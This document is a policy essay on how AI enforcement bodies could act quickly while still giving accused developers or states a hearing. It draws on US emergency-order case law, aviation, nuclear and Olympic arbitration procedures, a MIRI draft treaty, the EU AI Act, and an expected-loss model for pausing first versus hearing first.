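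A fair procedure can also be too slow. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that members can't switch off one another's AI infrastructure, and concludes that states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. It recommends that a state give four months' notice before withdrawing, partly because the fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months. Chekkouri's request took fourteen months. An accused state could give notice, withdraw and build a new data centre several months before a procedure that slow reached a finding.

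A credible ruling before a country's withdrawal takes effect could still make a difference. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and it tested a bomb three years later even though the UN doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. But North Korea had little trade or goodwill to lose, whereas a leading AI power might still depend on other countries for chips, chipmaking equipment or customers. Those countries would have to decide quickly whether to keep trading with it, and the ruling would give them a reason to stop.

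## How do other safety regulators act at once and still give a hearing?

Several regulators work much faster than the UN's Ombudsperson or the WTO's judges. They act first, or after a hearing of a few hours, and let the accused answer soon afterwards. For more than a century, American courts have let officials act before a hearing in urgent cases, most recently when the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. But the courts have limited how long officials can delay the hearing and what they can do in the meantime.

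### Poultry, strip mines and a banker

In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors demanded that a cold storage company hand over 47 barrels of poultry to be destroyed, saying it had gone bad. The company refused, so the officials stopped its whole business. The company argued in court that there was no emergency, because the poultry would keep for three months and the city had plenty of time to hold a hearing.

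In the U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), Justice Rufus Peckham replied that a hearing could take a long time, and that someone would have to guard the barrels until it ended, which would cost money and might not work. A model's weights would be even harder to guard, since a company can copy them and leave the original in place.

But the inspectors' opinion didn't bind the owner, who could sue afterwards. The people who had destroyed the food would then have to prove to a jury that it was unfit to eat. Peckham also wrote that stopping the rest of the company's business seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible".

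The company objected that once the poultry was destroyed, nobody could show that it had been good. Requiring the inspectors to prove it was bad partly answers that objection. But American law has since given officials much more protection from lawsuits, so an owner today may get nothing unless a statute provides compensation. An AI enforcement body could at least preserve the evidence by keeping a sealed copy of any model it stops.

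In 1977 Congress required federal officials to order a surface mine to stop at once if an inspection found an immediate danger to the public. It wanted to prevent disasters like the one at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, where a dam made of coal waste collapsed in 1972 and the flood killed 124 people. The mine's operator can ask for temporary relief from the order and must get an answer within five days. The order expires after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing at or near the mine.

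A trial judge in Virginia blocked these orders. Inspectors had issued three of them against one company, which lost a lot of money, and reviewers later overturned all three. The judge considered the inspectors' criteria too subjective and thought a company should get an answer within 24 hours.

In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed with him on both points. It found the criteria specific enough, since the law's test is whether a rational person would refuse to face the danger for as long as it took to fix. It also took the three overturned orders as a sign that the review process worked. That may be true, but a company had already lost the money by the time its order was overturned. The court added that a pattern of abuse might lead to a different result, but that three overturned orders were far from enough to show one.

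*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned the president of a small bank in Iowa. After a grand jury indicted him for lying to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, the FDIC suspended him without first holding a hearing. A 1966 law had allowed such suspensions without any hearing, before or after. In 1978, after another suspended banker won in court, Congress gave suspended bankers the right to a hearing afterwards.

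The justices unanimously upheld the new procedure. They said a government can postpone a hearing if it has an important reason to act promptly and a "substantial assurance" that its action isn't baseless. The indictment provided this assurance because an independent body, the grand jury, had already found probable cause. An AI enforcement body has no grand jury, but it could ask a second laboratory to repeat an alarming test overnight before issuing an order.

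The court also accepted that the banker might wait up to 90 days for a decision. It said the acceptable delay depends on how much the delay hurts the person, why the government needs it, and how likely the first decision is to be wrong. A pause order based on one unrepeated test should therefore get a much faster hearing than one based on findings that three laboratories support.

### Four systems built for speed

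The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies pilots, mechanics and airlines, and a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), hears their appeals. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the US Treasury Secretary appoint the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to take over and liquidate a large financial company whose collapse would threaten the economy. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) sends arbitrators to the Olympic Games to settle disputes on the spot.

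| | Nuclear orders | Aviation orders | Title II seizures | Olympic panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or the violation was wilful | An emergency that makes immediate action necessary for air safety | A company is in default or close to it, and its failure would endanger financial stability | A dispute during the Games or the ten days before they open |
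| Evidence required | "Adequate evidence", not mere suspicion | For the first ruling, the judge assumes the FAA's allegations are true | Enough that the Secretary's finding isn't "arbitrary and capricious" | Whatever persuades the panel, which can investigate the facts itself |
| Who reviews | A presiding officer, then the Commission | An NTSB judge | A federal court in Washington | Usually three arbitrators |
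| Clock | Staff reply in 5 days, but no fixed date for a ruling | 2 days to ask for review, a ruling 5 days later, a full hearing within 30 days of the appeal | 24 hours | 24 hours, with extensions in exceptional cases |
| Does the measure hold meanwhile? | Yes | Yes, unless the judge finds no emergency | It begins after the court rules or the 24 hours run out, then holds during any appeal | Yes, unless the panel suspends it |
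| Remedy for a mistake | The Commission lifts the order | The pilot gets the certificate back | An appeal within 30 days, while the liquidation continues | The athlete can compete, if the event isn't over |

The recipient of an order from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can usually challenge it before it takes effect (NRC, 2015). The NRC can make an order take effect immediately, but it has to give reasons. Under *§ 2.202 Orders* (eCFR), a recipient who contests the immediate effect must first present evidence that the order rests on suspicion or error. The NRC's staff must then persuade the presiding officer that their evidence is adequate. The officer can hear witnesses, but the recipient can't demand documents from the staff at this stage.

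If the officer sides with the company, the order stays in force until the Commission has considered the matter. That protects the public from a careless ruling, but it also lets the agency that issued the order decide whether to lift it.

The NRC could probably set a deadline for this review. Contested hearings on reactor and other licence applications had often taken years, but in October 2026 the agency finalised fixed schedules for them. It now aims to finish most of them in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). An operator whose reactor the agency has shut down needs a deadline even more than an applicant for a new licence.

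In aviation, a pilot's appeal normally suspends the FAA's order, but under *49 USC 44709* the agency can keep the order in effect by declaring an emergency. The pilot can then ask the NTSB to review that declaration. A judge decides, without a hearing, only whether letting the pilot fly during the appeal would probably endanger safety. Nobody can appeal that ruling to the full board because, as the NTSB explained in 2003, a second review would be hard to fit into the five days allowed for review.

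The pilot's full hearing is much more thorough. Both sides present evidence and question witnesses, typically for a day or two, according to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*. Under the aviation rules in the eCFR, the judge announces the decision orally at the end, and the loser has two days to appeal to the board. A pilot who loses the five-day ruling waits about a month for a judge to examine the facts.

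The Title II procedure gives a company a very fast hearing before the government seizes it. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's governors must normally recommend a seizure before the Treasury Secretary can decide on one. If the company objects, the Secretary asks the court for permission, and the company can oppose the request in a secret hearing. Anyone who recklessly reveals the case risks up to five years in prison, since news of it could start a panic.

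The judge considers only whether the target is a financial company and whether it is failing, and doesn't review the prediction that its collapse would hurt the economy. If the judge hasn't ruled after 24 hours, the government wins automatically, so the company gains nothing by stalling. This deadline is realistic partly because the largest financial companies have to give regulators plans for their own bankruptcy. But regulators have never used Title II, even when three large American banks failed in 2023, so how well a court could do this job in a day is untested.

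The Olympic panels have had much more practice, because CAS has sent them to the Games since 1996. One of their hardest cases came at the Beijing Winter Games in February 2022. The Russian figure skater Kamila Valieva, then 15, had failed a drug test in December, but the laboratory reported the result only after she had helped Russia win the team event. Russia's anti-doping agency suspended her and lifted the suspension a day later. International sports bodies asked CAS to reinstate the suspension.

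The panel heard the case on a Sunday evening and ruled on Monday afternoon, the day before Valieva's next event. It let her skate, mainly because of her age, the late test result and the harm she would suffer if she missed the Games and later proved innocent. It didn't decide whether she had broken the doping rules. Almost two years later, another CAS panel found that she had and disqualified her from the date of the test.

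Given the time available, the first panel sensibly asked who should bear the risk until someone could decide the case properly. In sport, organisers can reallocate the medals if the panel gets this wrong, but an AI panel that let a dangerous training run continue might have no way to undo the harm.

### How often emergency orders are wrong

The FAA has the best public record of how such cases end. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1998) counted 3,742 emergency orders among the 137,506 enforcement cases that the FAA closed in fiscal years 1990 to 1997. Emergency orders made up 3% of all cases, but 18% of those in which the agency tried to suspend or revoke a certificate.

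| How the case ended | The FAA first revoked the certificate | The FAA first suspended it |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | 1,656 | 35 |
| Suspension | 322 | 887 |
| The FAA dropped the case | 83 | 87 |
| Reversal of the FAA's action | 43 | 9 |
| Another outcome, or unknown | 207 | 413 |
| Total | 2,311 | 1,431 |

Only 52 cases, or 1.4%, ended in a reversal. The FAA dropped another 170 because it found no violation or couldn't prove one. FAA officials told GAO that so many orders stood because the agency was reluctant to issue them without clear and convincing evidence.

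The record looks worse if overly severe measures count as mistakes. About 19% of the emergency revocations ended in a suspension, a reversal or no penalty. Some of the reductions may have been settlements, and a pilot who accepted a suspension wasn't necessarily innocent, but the agency still began with a harsher measure than it ended with. A low reversal rate can also mean that few people appealed or that reviewers rarely disagreed with the agency, and GAO's figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

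Companies seem to have had some success too. LegiStorm's *Aviation Safety* (1991) summarises an earlier GAO report on 52 emergency revocations of air taxi and commuter operators' certificates between 1987 and 1991. Five of the revocations ended in a reversal or a lesser penalty.

GAO's figures are also a reason to doubt how urgent many of these emergencies were. In half of the cases, the FAA took more than about four months to issue the order after learning of the violation, and in a few it took over two years. The pilot or company could keep operating in the meantime. Officials said some investigations were complex, particularly if someone had falsified records. That explains the delay, but an agency that has investigated for four months could usually wait two more days to hear the other side.

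Nuclear orders are harder to assess. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports that the NRC took 71 "escalated" enforcement actions in 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many were immediately effective orders or how many of those orders were successfully challenged.

### Where later hearings fail

A hearing comes too late if the penalty has already been served. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), which the Supreme Court later described in *Mallen*, a state had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after finding drugs in one of his horses. The Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing. But it found a due process violation because the law allowed so much delay afterwards that he would quite possibly serve all 15 days before the hearing took place.

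A business can also fail during a delay that courts consider reasonable. While the Iowa banker's case was before the Supreme Court, the state closed his bank and another bank took over its deposits. Nothing suggests that his suspension caused this, but by then winning his job back would have meant little. Similarly, a small AI developer with enough cash for two months would run out of money before a decision that took 90 days. A large developer could survive the wait, so a slow procedure does the most harm to companies with the least money.

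Interim measures can also become permanent without anyone deciding that they should. In February 2002, after the September 11 attacks, the NRC ordered every operating nuclear power plant to adopt "interim" security measures at once. It didn't write broader permanent rules to cover them until 2009. The measures may well have been justified throughout, but the delay shows how little pressure an agency is under to revisit an order with no expiry date.

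Another danger is a reviewer who accepts every claim of urgency. Congress created the five-day aviation review in 2000, after the FAA grounded the aerobatic pilot Bob Hoover even though several doctors had found him fit to fly. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* found that none of the 24 people who asked for a review in the first six months got a stay. The NTSB rejected six requests for procedural mistakes, such as missing the deadline or forgetting to attach the order.

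Baird, an aircraft dispatcher at Continental Airlines, also challenged an FAA emergency order. In March 2000, during an FAA audit of the school where she had trained, she sent the agency certified evidence that she had completed the course. She heard nothing until August, when the FAA suspended her certificate on an emergency basis. The NTSB's chief judge, William Fowler, found the FAA's silence "quite dismaying" but upheld its decision to treat the case as an emergency, because he had to assume that the FAA was right about her training.

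In another case, Fowler ruled that an emergency could be serious without being urgent. When AVweb's writer asked him what could ever justify a stay, he replied, "It would be hard to think of any." The judge's own answer is hard to dismiss, though twenty-four requests are too few to prove that the review could never succeed.

The rules have since become slightly more generous to pilots. The business aviation group NBAA (2012) reported that the NTSB had kept the assumption that the FAA's allegations are true, despite objections. But the current rules let both sides submit evidence about whether there is an emergency. A 2012 law also lets pilots go to a federal trial court, which conducts a "substantive independent and expedited review" of the decision to make an order effective immediately, according to the NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings*.

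Some pilots' lawyers still think the FAA misuses its emergency powers. In AOPA's *The FAA is Declaring Emergencies to Get Priority Handling from the NTSB*, Daniel Hassing, a lawyer for the pilots' association, describes a rule that generally stops the agency from acting on events more than six months old, unless the pilot lacks the necessary qualifications. Hassing says the FAA investigates slowly, then alleges a lack of qualifications and declares an emergency to get around the limit. He represents pilots, so he sees more of the agency's worst cases than its best. But an AI enforcement body could be tempted to do the same if emergency orders were its quickest route to a settlement.

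Fast review also depends on judges being available. When the US government ran out of funding in October 2025, the NTSB sent all its judges home. Its *Notice of Unavailability* (2025) told parties that it couldn't hold even emergency hearings. Under the aviation rules, an order stays in effect even if the judge misses the deadline for reviewing it.

### What an AI body could copy

The fastest systems have their reviewers ready before a dispute begins. The Court of Arbitration for Sport chooses its arbitrators before each Olympic Games, and the National Transportation Safety Board employs its judges full-time. An AI enforcement body would probably have few emergencies, but it would still need reviewers on standby and substitutes for when they were away. It should also fund them separately, so that a budget dispute couldn't leave a company under an order with nobody to hear its challenge.

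The reviewers also need questions they can answer in a few days, such as whether the enforcement body tested the version the company was running, whether a second team got the same result, and whether serious harm could happen before a full hearing. They couldn't settle in that time whether a model might start a pandemic. The NRC's test suits this kind of review better than the FAA's because it lets a company present evidence that the regulator's factual claims are wrong.

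On the aviation timetable, Anthropic could have asked for a review of the order against Fable 5 within two days of the 12 June letter and would have had a ruling by about 19 June, eleven days before the government lifted the controls. But it would probably have lost if the judge had assumed that the government's account was true. If the judge had instead required adequate evidence, the government would have had to answer Anthropic's comparison with weaker models.

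A deadline also needs a rule for what happens if the reviewers miss it. Under Title II, the government wins if the court hasn't ruled within 24 hours, while a surface mine can reopen after 30 days if officials haven't held a hearing. The mining rule puts pressure on the officials who can speed things up, but under a similar rule for AI, a dangerous model could be released because of a scheduling problem. An AI regulator could instead keep the order in force and pay the company for each day the decision was late. Officials would then have a reason to hurry that doesn't put the public at risk, but only if the payments came from their own budget.

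Title II's secrecy would need some adjustment for AI. It is mainly meant to prevent public panic, so telling the failing company first does no harm. But an AI developer could use the 24 hours to evade the order, so the body would have to secure the weights or freeze the training run before the hearing began.

The Olympic panels come closest to a system for judging a government accused of breaking a treaty, though none of these systems was designed for that. The panels can rule on disputes between people and organisations from different countries because everyone who enters the Games agrees to their authority in advance. On the morning the 2018 Winter Games opened, the Court of Arbitration for Sport rejected claims by 47 Russian athletes and coaches whom the International Olympic Committee had refused to invite. The committee didn't need Russia's help to enforce the result, since it controlled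 who could take part. Governments could agree to accept fast rulings when they join an AI treaty, but enforcing those rulings would still depend on leverage such as the supply of chips.

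## What process do AI laws and draft treaties provide?

The most detailed proposal for an AI treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published in November 2025. They believe superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction, so their treaty would stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely. The treaty would create an enforcement body with drastic powers but wouldn't give companies a right to a hearing.

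### Stopping a training run under the draft treaty

The draft measures training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit slightly below what near-frontier models needed in August 2025. It requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP but not for smaller ones.

To get approval, a government reports the run, including its code and data, to a new Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. Either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes, and they don't have to give reasons or meet a deadline. Inspectors can't take data or storage devices away, which gives the developer some protection for its secrets.

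An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allowed a training run to go ahead if the international agency hadn't replied within 30 days. The agency could extend that period as often as it liked, but a government could appeal against excessive delay. The November draft dropped both the 30-day rule and the right to appeal.

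Once a run has started, the technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the body considers the run safe. The draft doesn't require a hearing, written reasons or a date for reconsidering the order. It also lets the body pause a whole class of training runs, so one alarming result could stop developers who had nothing to do with it.

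The only check on a pause order is political. The United States and China, the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, can each veto the technical body's decisions. The American government could therefore protect an American developer from a justified pause. A developer in Brazil might be unable to get a mistaken pause lifted unless the United States or China took its side.

The draft is more careful about emergency changes to the training limits. The head of the technical body can change a limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The same rule, including the 30-day approval requirement, would work for pause orders.

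Companies have no right to be heard at any stage, since only governments can use the disputes procedure. A company could ask its own government for help or sue in its own country's courts. The earlier version of the treaty lets researchers and organisations ask officials which research it restricts, but this doesn't allow them to contest an accusation. The terrorism sanctions list had a similar gap, and European courts annulled the measures that applied the list.

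### Disputes between governments

Article XI gives an accused government more process than a company gets. Any member can raise a concern by notifying the accused government, the head of the technical body and the Council. The accused government must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days. MIRI's researchers based this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for the explanation.

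If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council to step in. The Council can request more documents from the technical body, hold closed technical sessions, or order a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If it finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the use of force.

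Article XI sets no deadline for the Council's ruling and no standard of proof. An accused government has no guaranteed access to the evidence, no right to attend the closed sessions and no appeal. Leaving the treaty wouldn't help it much, because it would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

How quickly the Council could decide a technical dispute would depend on what was disputed. Suppose the United States accuses another country of running a secret data centre. The explanation arrives on day five, the Council orders an inspection on day six, and the country must let inspectors in by day seven. The inspectors could determine that afternoon whether the building contains thousands of AI chips, but specialists might need weeks to read the training code and rerun parts of it to determine whether it uses a forbidden method.

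Training could be faster than either. The draft uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its unit of computing power, and an H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, which allows for ordinary inefficiency, 10,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about 2.3 days, two and a half days before the accused government's explanation was due.

That is less serious than it sounds, because MIRI's researchers deliberately set the limit below the level they consider dangerous. A run a thousand times larger would take the same data centre more than six years, and a data centre with 100,000 H100s nearly eight months. A Council that took two weeks would be too late to stop a country from breaking the rule, but it could still stop a much larger run. If better training methods made smaller runs dangerous, the Council would have less time.

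The larger obstacle is that the Council acts only by consensus, and the draft doesn't exclude a member from its own case. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a few allies of the accused country can't block an inspection. The earlier version of the AI treaty had a 15-member Council that could approve an inspection by majority vote. The switch to consensus may make the treaty more attractive to the two leading AI powers, but it leaves the disputes procedure weakest against the countries most able to build superintelligence.

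### Using force before a ruling

A government that doesn't trust this process can act alone. Article XII lets any member take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. These actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. They must be necessary and proportionate, and the government should normally try sanctions or the UN Security Council first, though it can skip those steps in an emergency.

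The draft's definitions make the evidence easier to find, because anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be aiming for superintelligence. A laboratory that exceeded them by miscounting its operations would fall under the same presumption as a secret military project, and the draft doesn't specify how the laboratory could prove its innocence. The proportionality requirement should prevent an air strike over a miscount, but the attacking government would be the first to judge whether a strike was proportionate.

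The attacker must publish a statement that explains its purpose, identifies the targets and sets the conditions for stopping, which give the target a way to end the attack. It can delay the statement for security reasons. This is more than Anthropic's customers got when Fable 5 went offline, but the target has no right to see the evidence or respond to it before the attack.

Other treaty members must not retaliate against a measured protective action. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members don't themselves have to enforce the ban against countries outside the treaty, but they must assist reasonable measures or at least not impede them.

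The Council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise the attacker if the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. This review is a kind of hearing, but Article XII offers no compensation for a mistaken strike. If the attacker is the United States or China, it can block a finding against itself. The earlier version of Article XII, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also required the Council to report to a conference of all the members, where the target could at least have heard the Council's conclusions.

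MIRI's researchers say they chose short deadlines in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling before using force. They also accept, realistically, that no treaty can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires. But a promised explanation within five days gives a frightened government little reason to wait if the ruling might never come.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

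The EU's AI Act, which is already law, grants much milder powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, test the models, require changes and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office, which uses these powers for the Commission, was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies as enforcement began.

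Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The Commission can also ask the provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office may hold talks with the provider first, but the provider can't insist on them. If the provider offers during the talks to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

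Article 94 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024), gives AI providers the rights that companies already have under an EU product safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). An authority must give the company at least ten working days to respond before acting. It must also state the exact grounds for a measure, inform the company without delay and tell it how to challenge the measure.

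If the matter is too urgent to hear the company first, the authority can act immediately. It must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. Lawmakers wrote this rule for dangerous toys and faulty appliances, but it is close to what many critics of the Fable 5 order wanted.

Fines require more procedure. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. If the provider appeals, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The risk of an increase might discourage appeals with little chance of success.

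The implementing rules, which took effect on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, contain a useful way to handle sensitive evidence. The provider gets the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with confidential parts removed. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the full file, sometimes only at the Commission's offices, but they can't tell the provider what the confidential documents contain.

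Unlike Britain's special advocates, these advisers work for the accused and can keep talking to it after reading the file. In the hypothetical case of the half-trained model, they could ask the company's engineers which versions existed and how each worked, as long as their questions didn't reveal the secret evidence. They could then tell the Commission if its test had used the wrong version.

The provider's answer must be in writing and no longer than 50 pages, not counting supporting evidence. The rules don't provide for an oral hearing. The provider can also object to an outside expert the Commission has appointed to test its model, for instance because the expert has worked for a rival.

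Companies seem to have gained some procedural protections from the public consultation on these rules. The draft allowed 14 days for the written answer. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, asked in its *Consultation Response* (2026) for at least four weeks, or two months in complex cases, and for a way to object to experts. The final rules allow at least 21 days, with possible extensions, and include the right to object.

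CCIA Europe also wanted the Commission to drop its new power to issue interim orders, but the Commission kept it. The association argued that the power gave providers no right to be heard. That objection is weak if Article 94 covers interim orders, as its wording suggests. The association had a stronger argument that the AI Act never gave the Commission this power over models. The Act required the Commission to write procedures for evaluations and fines, and an order that keeps a model off the market is neither. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, so an interim order only lets it act sooner. A provider that received such an order would probably ask the EU's courts to settle the question.

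### American requests and promises

The US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary federal testing of frontier models and stated that this wasn't a licensing system. Londoño argues that it has become one in practice. OpenAI reportedly delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the White House's request. Anthropic's models came under export controls, even though the company said it had tested them with officials, who assured it that the models were safe.

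Two cases within a few weeks illustrate a problem with voluntary systems, though they don't prove that every company faces the same pressure. A request isn't a legal decision, so a company that agrees to a delay gets no written reasons and has nothing to appeal. A company that refuses can't know what the government will do, because the order doesn't set out a penalty.

In September 2026, companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of any kind). The accord is only a promise, so a company accused of breaking it would face no formal proceeding under it. The government would have to use a separate law to punish the company, as it did with Fable 5.

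### A proposed ban and two state laws

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI rather than rely on promises. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and Congress hasn't passed it.

Under a ban on superintelligence, officials at a hearing would have to show that a system met the legal definition of superintelligence, rather than that it was likely to cause a catastrophe. That should be quicker to decide if the definition relies on things that are easy to measure, but companies will dispute a vague definition.

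If Congress chose a licensing system instead, existing law would require some process unless Congress made an exception. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a federal agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to fix the problem before suspending or revoking the licence. The agency can skip these steps if the violation was wilful or if public health or safety requires it to act sooner.

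In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) studied how American courts might treat a law requiring approval before a company could release a model. They considered the due process risks negligible but warned that administrative procedure might be too slow for AI. They also advised lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. This matters because the Constitution protects people against losing something they already have. A company waiting for its first approval has a weaker claim to a hearing than one whose approved model the government wants to withdraw.

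Their conclusion is plausible for a licensing law with its own procedure, but it doesn't extend to improvised measures. The following year, Judge Lin ruled that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's due process rights by designating it a security risk without notice.

California and New York enforce their AI laws through the courts. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, by suing for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027, imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York legislators first passed a version that banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but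 the final version dropped that ban.

A developer sued under either law can see the evidence, question witnesses and appeal before it has to pay. But neither law provides a quick way to stop a dangerous model. A company earning $20 million a day would make $1 million in 72 minutes.

California offers quick relief to employees punished for reporting a danger. They can ask a judge for a temporary order against the developer, and the order stays in effect during an appeal. The law doesn't allow orders against dangerous models, though the legislature could have allowed them under the same rule.

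### Speed and process compared

These texts provide very different protections, even when the same authority is acting:

| | Draft treaty: pause order | Draft treaty: dispute between states | EU: urgent interim order | EU: fine | California and New York: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None required | Before the Council considers the case | With the order | Preliminary findings | The lawsuit |
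| Evidence | No right to see it | Whatever the Council considers appropriate | The exact grounds, but no right to the file yet | The file, with secrets only for outside advisers | Both sides exchange evidence |
| Chance to answer | None | Five days to explain | As soon as possible afterwards | At least 21 days, in writing | A full court case |
| Deadline for a decision | None | None | A "prompt" review | Within five years of the conduct, though investigations can extend this | None |
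| Appeal | None, but the United States or China can veto the order | None | EU courts | EU courts, which can change the amount | State appeal courts |
| Stay | None | None | Only if a court grants one | Only if a court grants one | Usually, if the company posts a bond |

The treaty's pause orders and protective actions are fast but give the accused almost no process. Informal pressure from the American government also gives them almost none. State penalties and EU fines give the accused much better protections, but neither can stop a model in an emergency.

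Only the EU's interim order combines speed with a hearing, but the rules for it are incomplete. They set no expiry date for the order and require a hearing only "as soon as possible", which could mean three days or three months. The Pentagon's review of Anthropic's exclusion shows how slow an authority can be when the law sets no deadline. The provider also has no right to read the Commission's file until it receives preliminary findings, which may come long after the order.

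The order may also be hard to enforce. Under the AI Act, a provider that refuses to withdraw a model faces a fine, but one that expected to earn more than 3% of its turnover from the model might choose to pay it. The Commission would have even less control over an open-weight model once people had downloaded it.

The Commission also has less power before a model is released. It can keep a finished model off the EU market, but the Act exempts much of the earlier research and testing. If the half-trained model were in a data centre in Texas, the Commission might have no legal way to pause the training run. The draft treaty would let officials stop the run that night, but the company would have no right to object that the officials had tested the wrong version.

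## How much process can a body guarding against catastrophe afford?

American courts usually decide how much process someone is due by applying the test that Judge Lin used in Anthropic's case. The test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a U.S. Supreme Court case about disability benefits. A state agency sent George Eldridge a questionnaire, obtained two medical reports and wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended. He wrote back disputing part of this, and his payments stopped. He could have had a full hearing afterwards, but he sued, arguing that the hearing should have come first. The lower courts agreed with him, partly because *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) had given people on welfare that right.

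The Supreme Court weighed the disabled worker's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's interest, and ruled against him, six to two. It reasoned that a disabled worker probably needed the money less than someone on welfare, because disability payments didn't depend on poverty. It also thought a hearing with witnesses would add little, because doctors' written reports would settle most cases.

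Eldridge had received a good deal of process before his payments stopped. The agency had to tell him its reasons, let him see its evidence and accept a written reply. If he won later, he would also get the missed payments. But back pay can't repair everything, and Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture in the meantime.

The court didn't explain how to weigh the three factors against one another. The federal appeals judge Richard Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, gave a method for interim orders in private lawsuits. He said a judge should multiply the harm from each possible mistake by its probability, then choose the course with the smaller expected harm. Posner offered this as an aid to thinking and admitted that judges usually can't put numbers on the harms and probabilities.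 The same warning applies to using his method for AI.

### Stop first or hear first?

Suppose an enforcement body suspects that an AI activity is dangerous. It can stop the activity now and hear the company afterwards, or hear the company first and let the activity continue until the hearing is over. For simplicity, assume that the hearing always reaches the right answer and that stopping the activity removes the danger completely.

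| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the activity is dangerous | Varies |
| *h* | Chance of a catastrophe on any one day, if the activity is dangerous | 0.0001, or one in 10,000 |
| *L* | Loss from a catastrophe | $10 trillion |
| *c* | Cost of each day of a wrongful stop | $50 million |
| *T* | Length of the hearing in days | Varies |

These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured them. A loss of $10 trillion equals a million deaths if each death counts as a loss of $10 million.

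Waiting for the hearing has an expected loss of about *p* × *h* × *T* × *L*. Stopping the activity first has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *c* × *T*, because stopping does harm only if the activity was safe. *T* cancels out, so the body should stop the activity first if *p* × *h* × *L* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *c*. With the values in the table, this is true when *p* is above about 4.8%.

The length of the hearing therefore doesn't settle whether the stop or the hearing should come first. If *p* is 10%, waiting through a 30-day hearing costs $3 billion on average and stopping first costs $1.35 billion. For a three-day hearing, both figures are a tenth as large, so stopping first is still better. A slow hearing makes both choices more expensive, so although people often cite slow hearings as a reason to act before them, they are a better reason to speed up the hearing.

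### The cost of lost cooperation

A company that loses two weeks to a mistaken order may also become less willing to report problems or let testers in. Let *K* be the value of the cooperation lost when an order issued without a prior hearing proves mistaken. The expected loss from stopping first is then (1 − *p*) × (*cT* + *K*).

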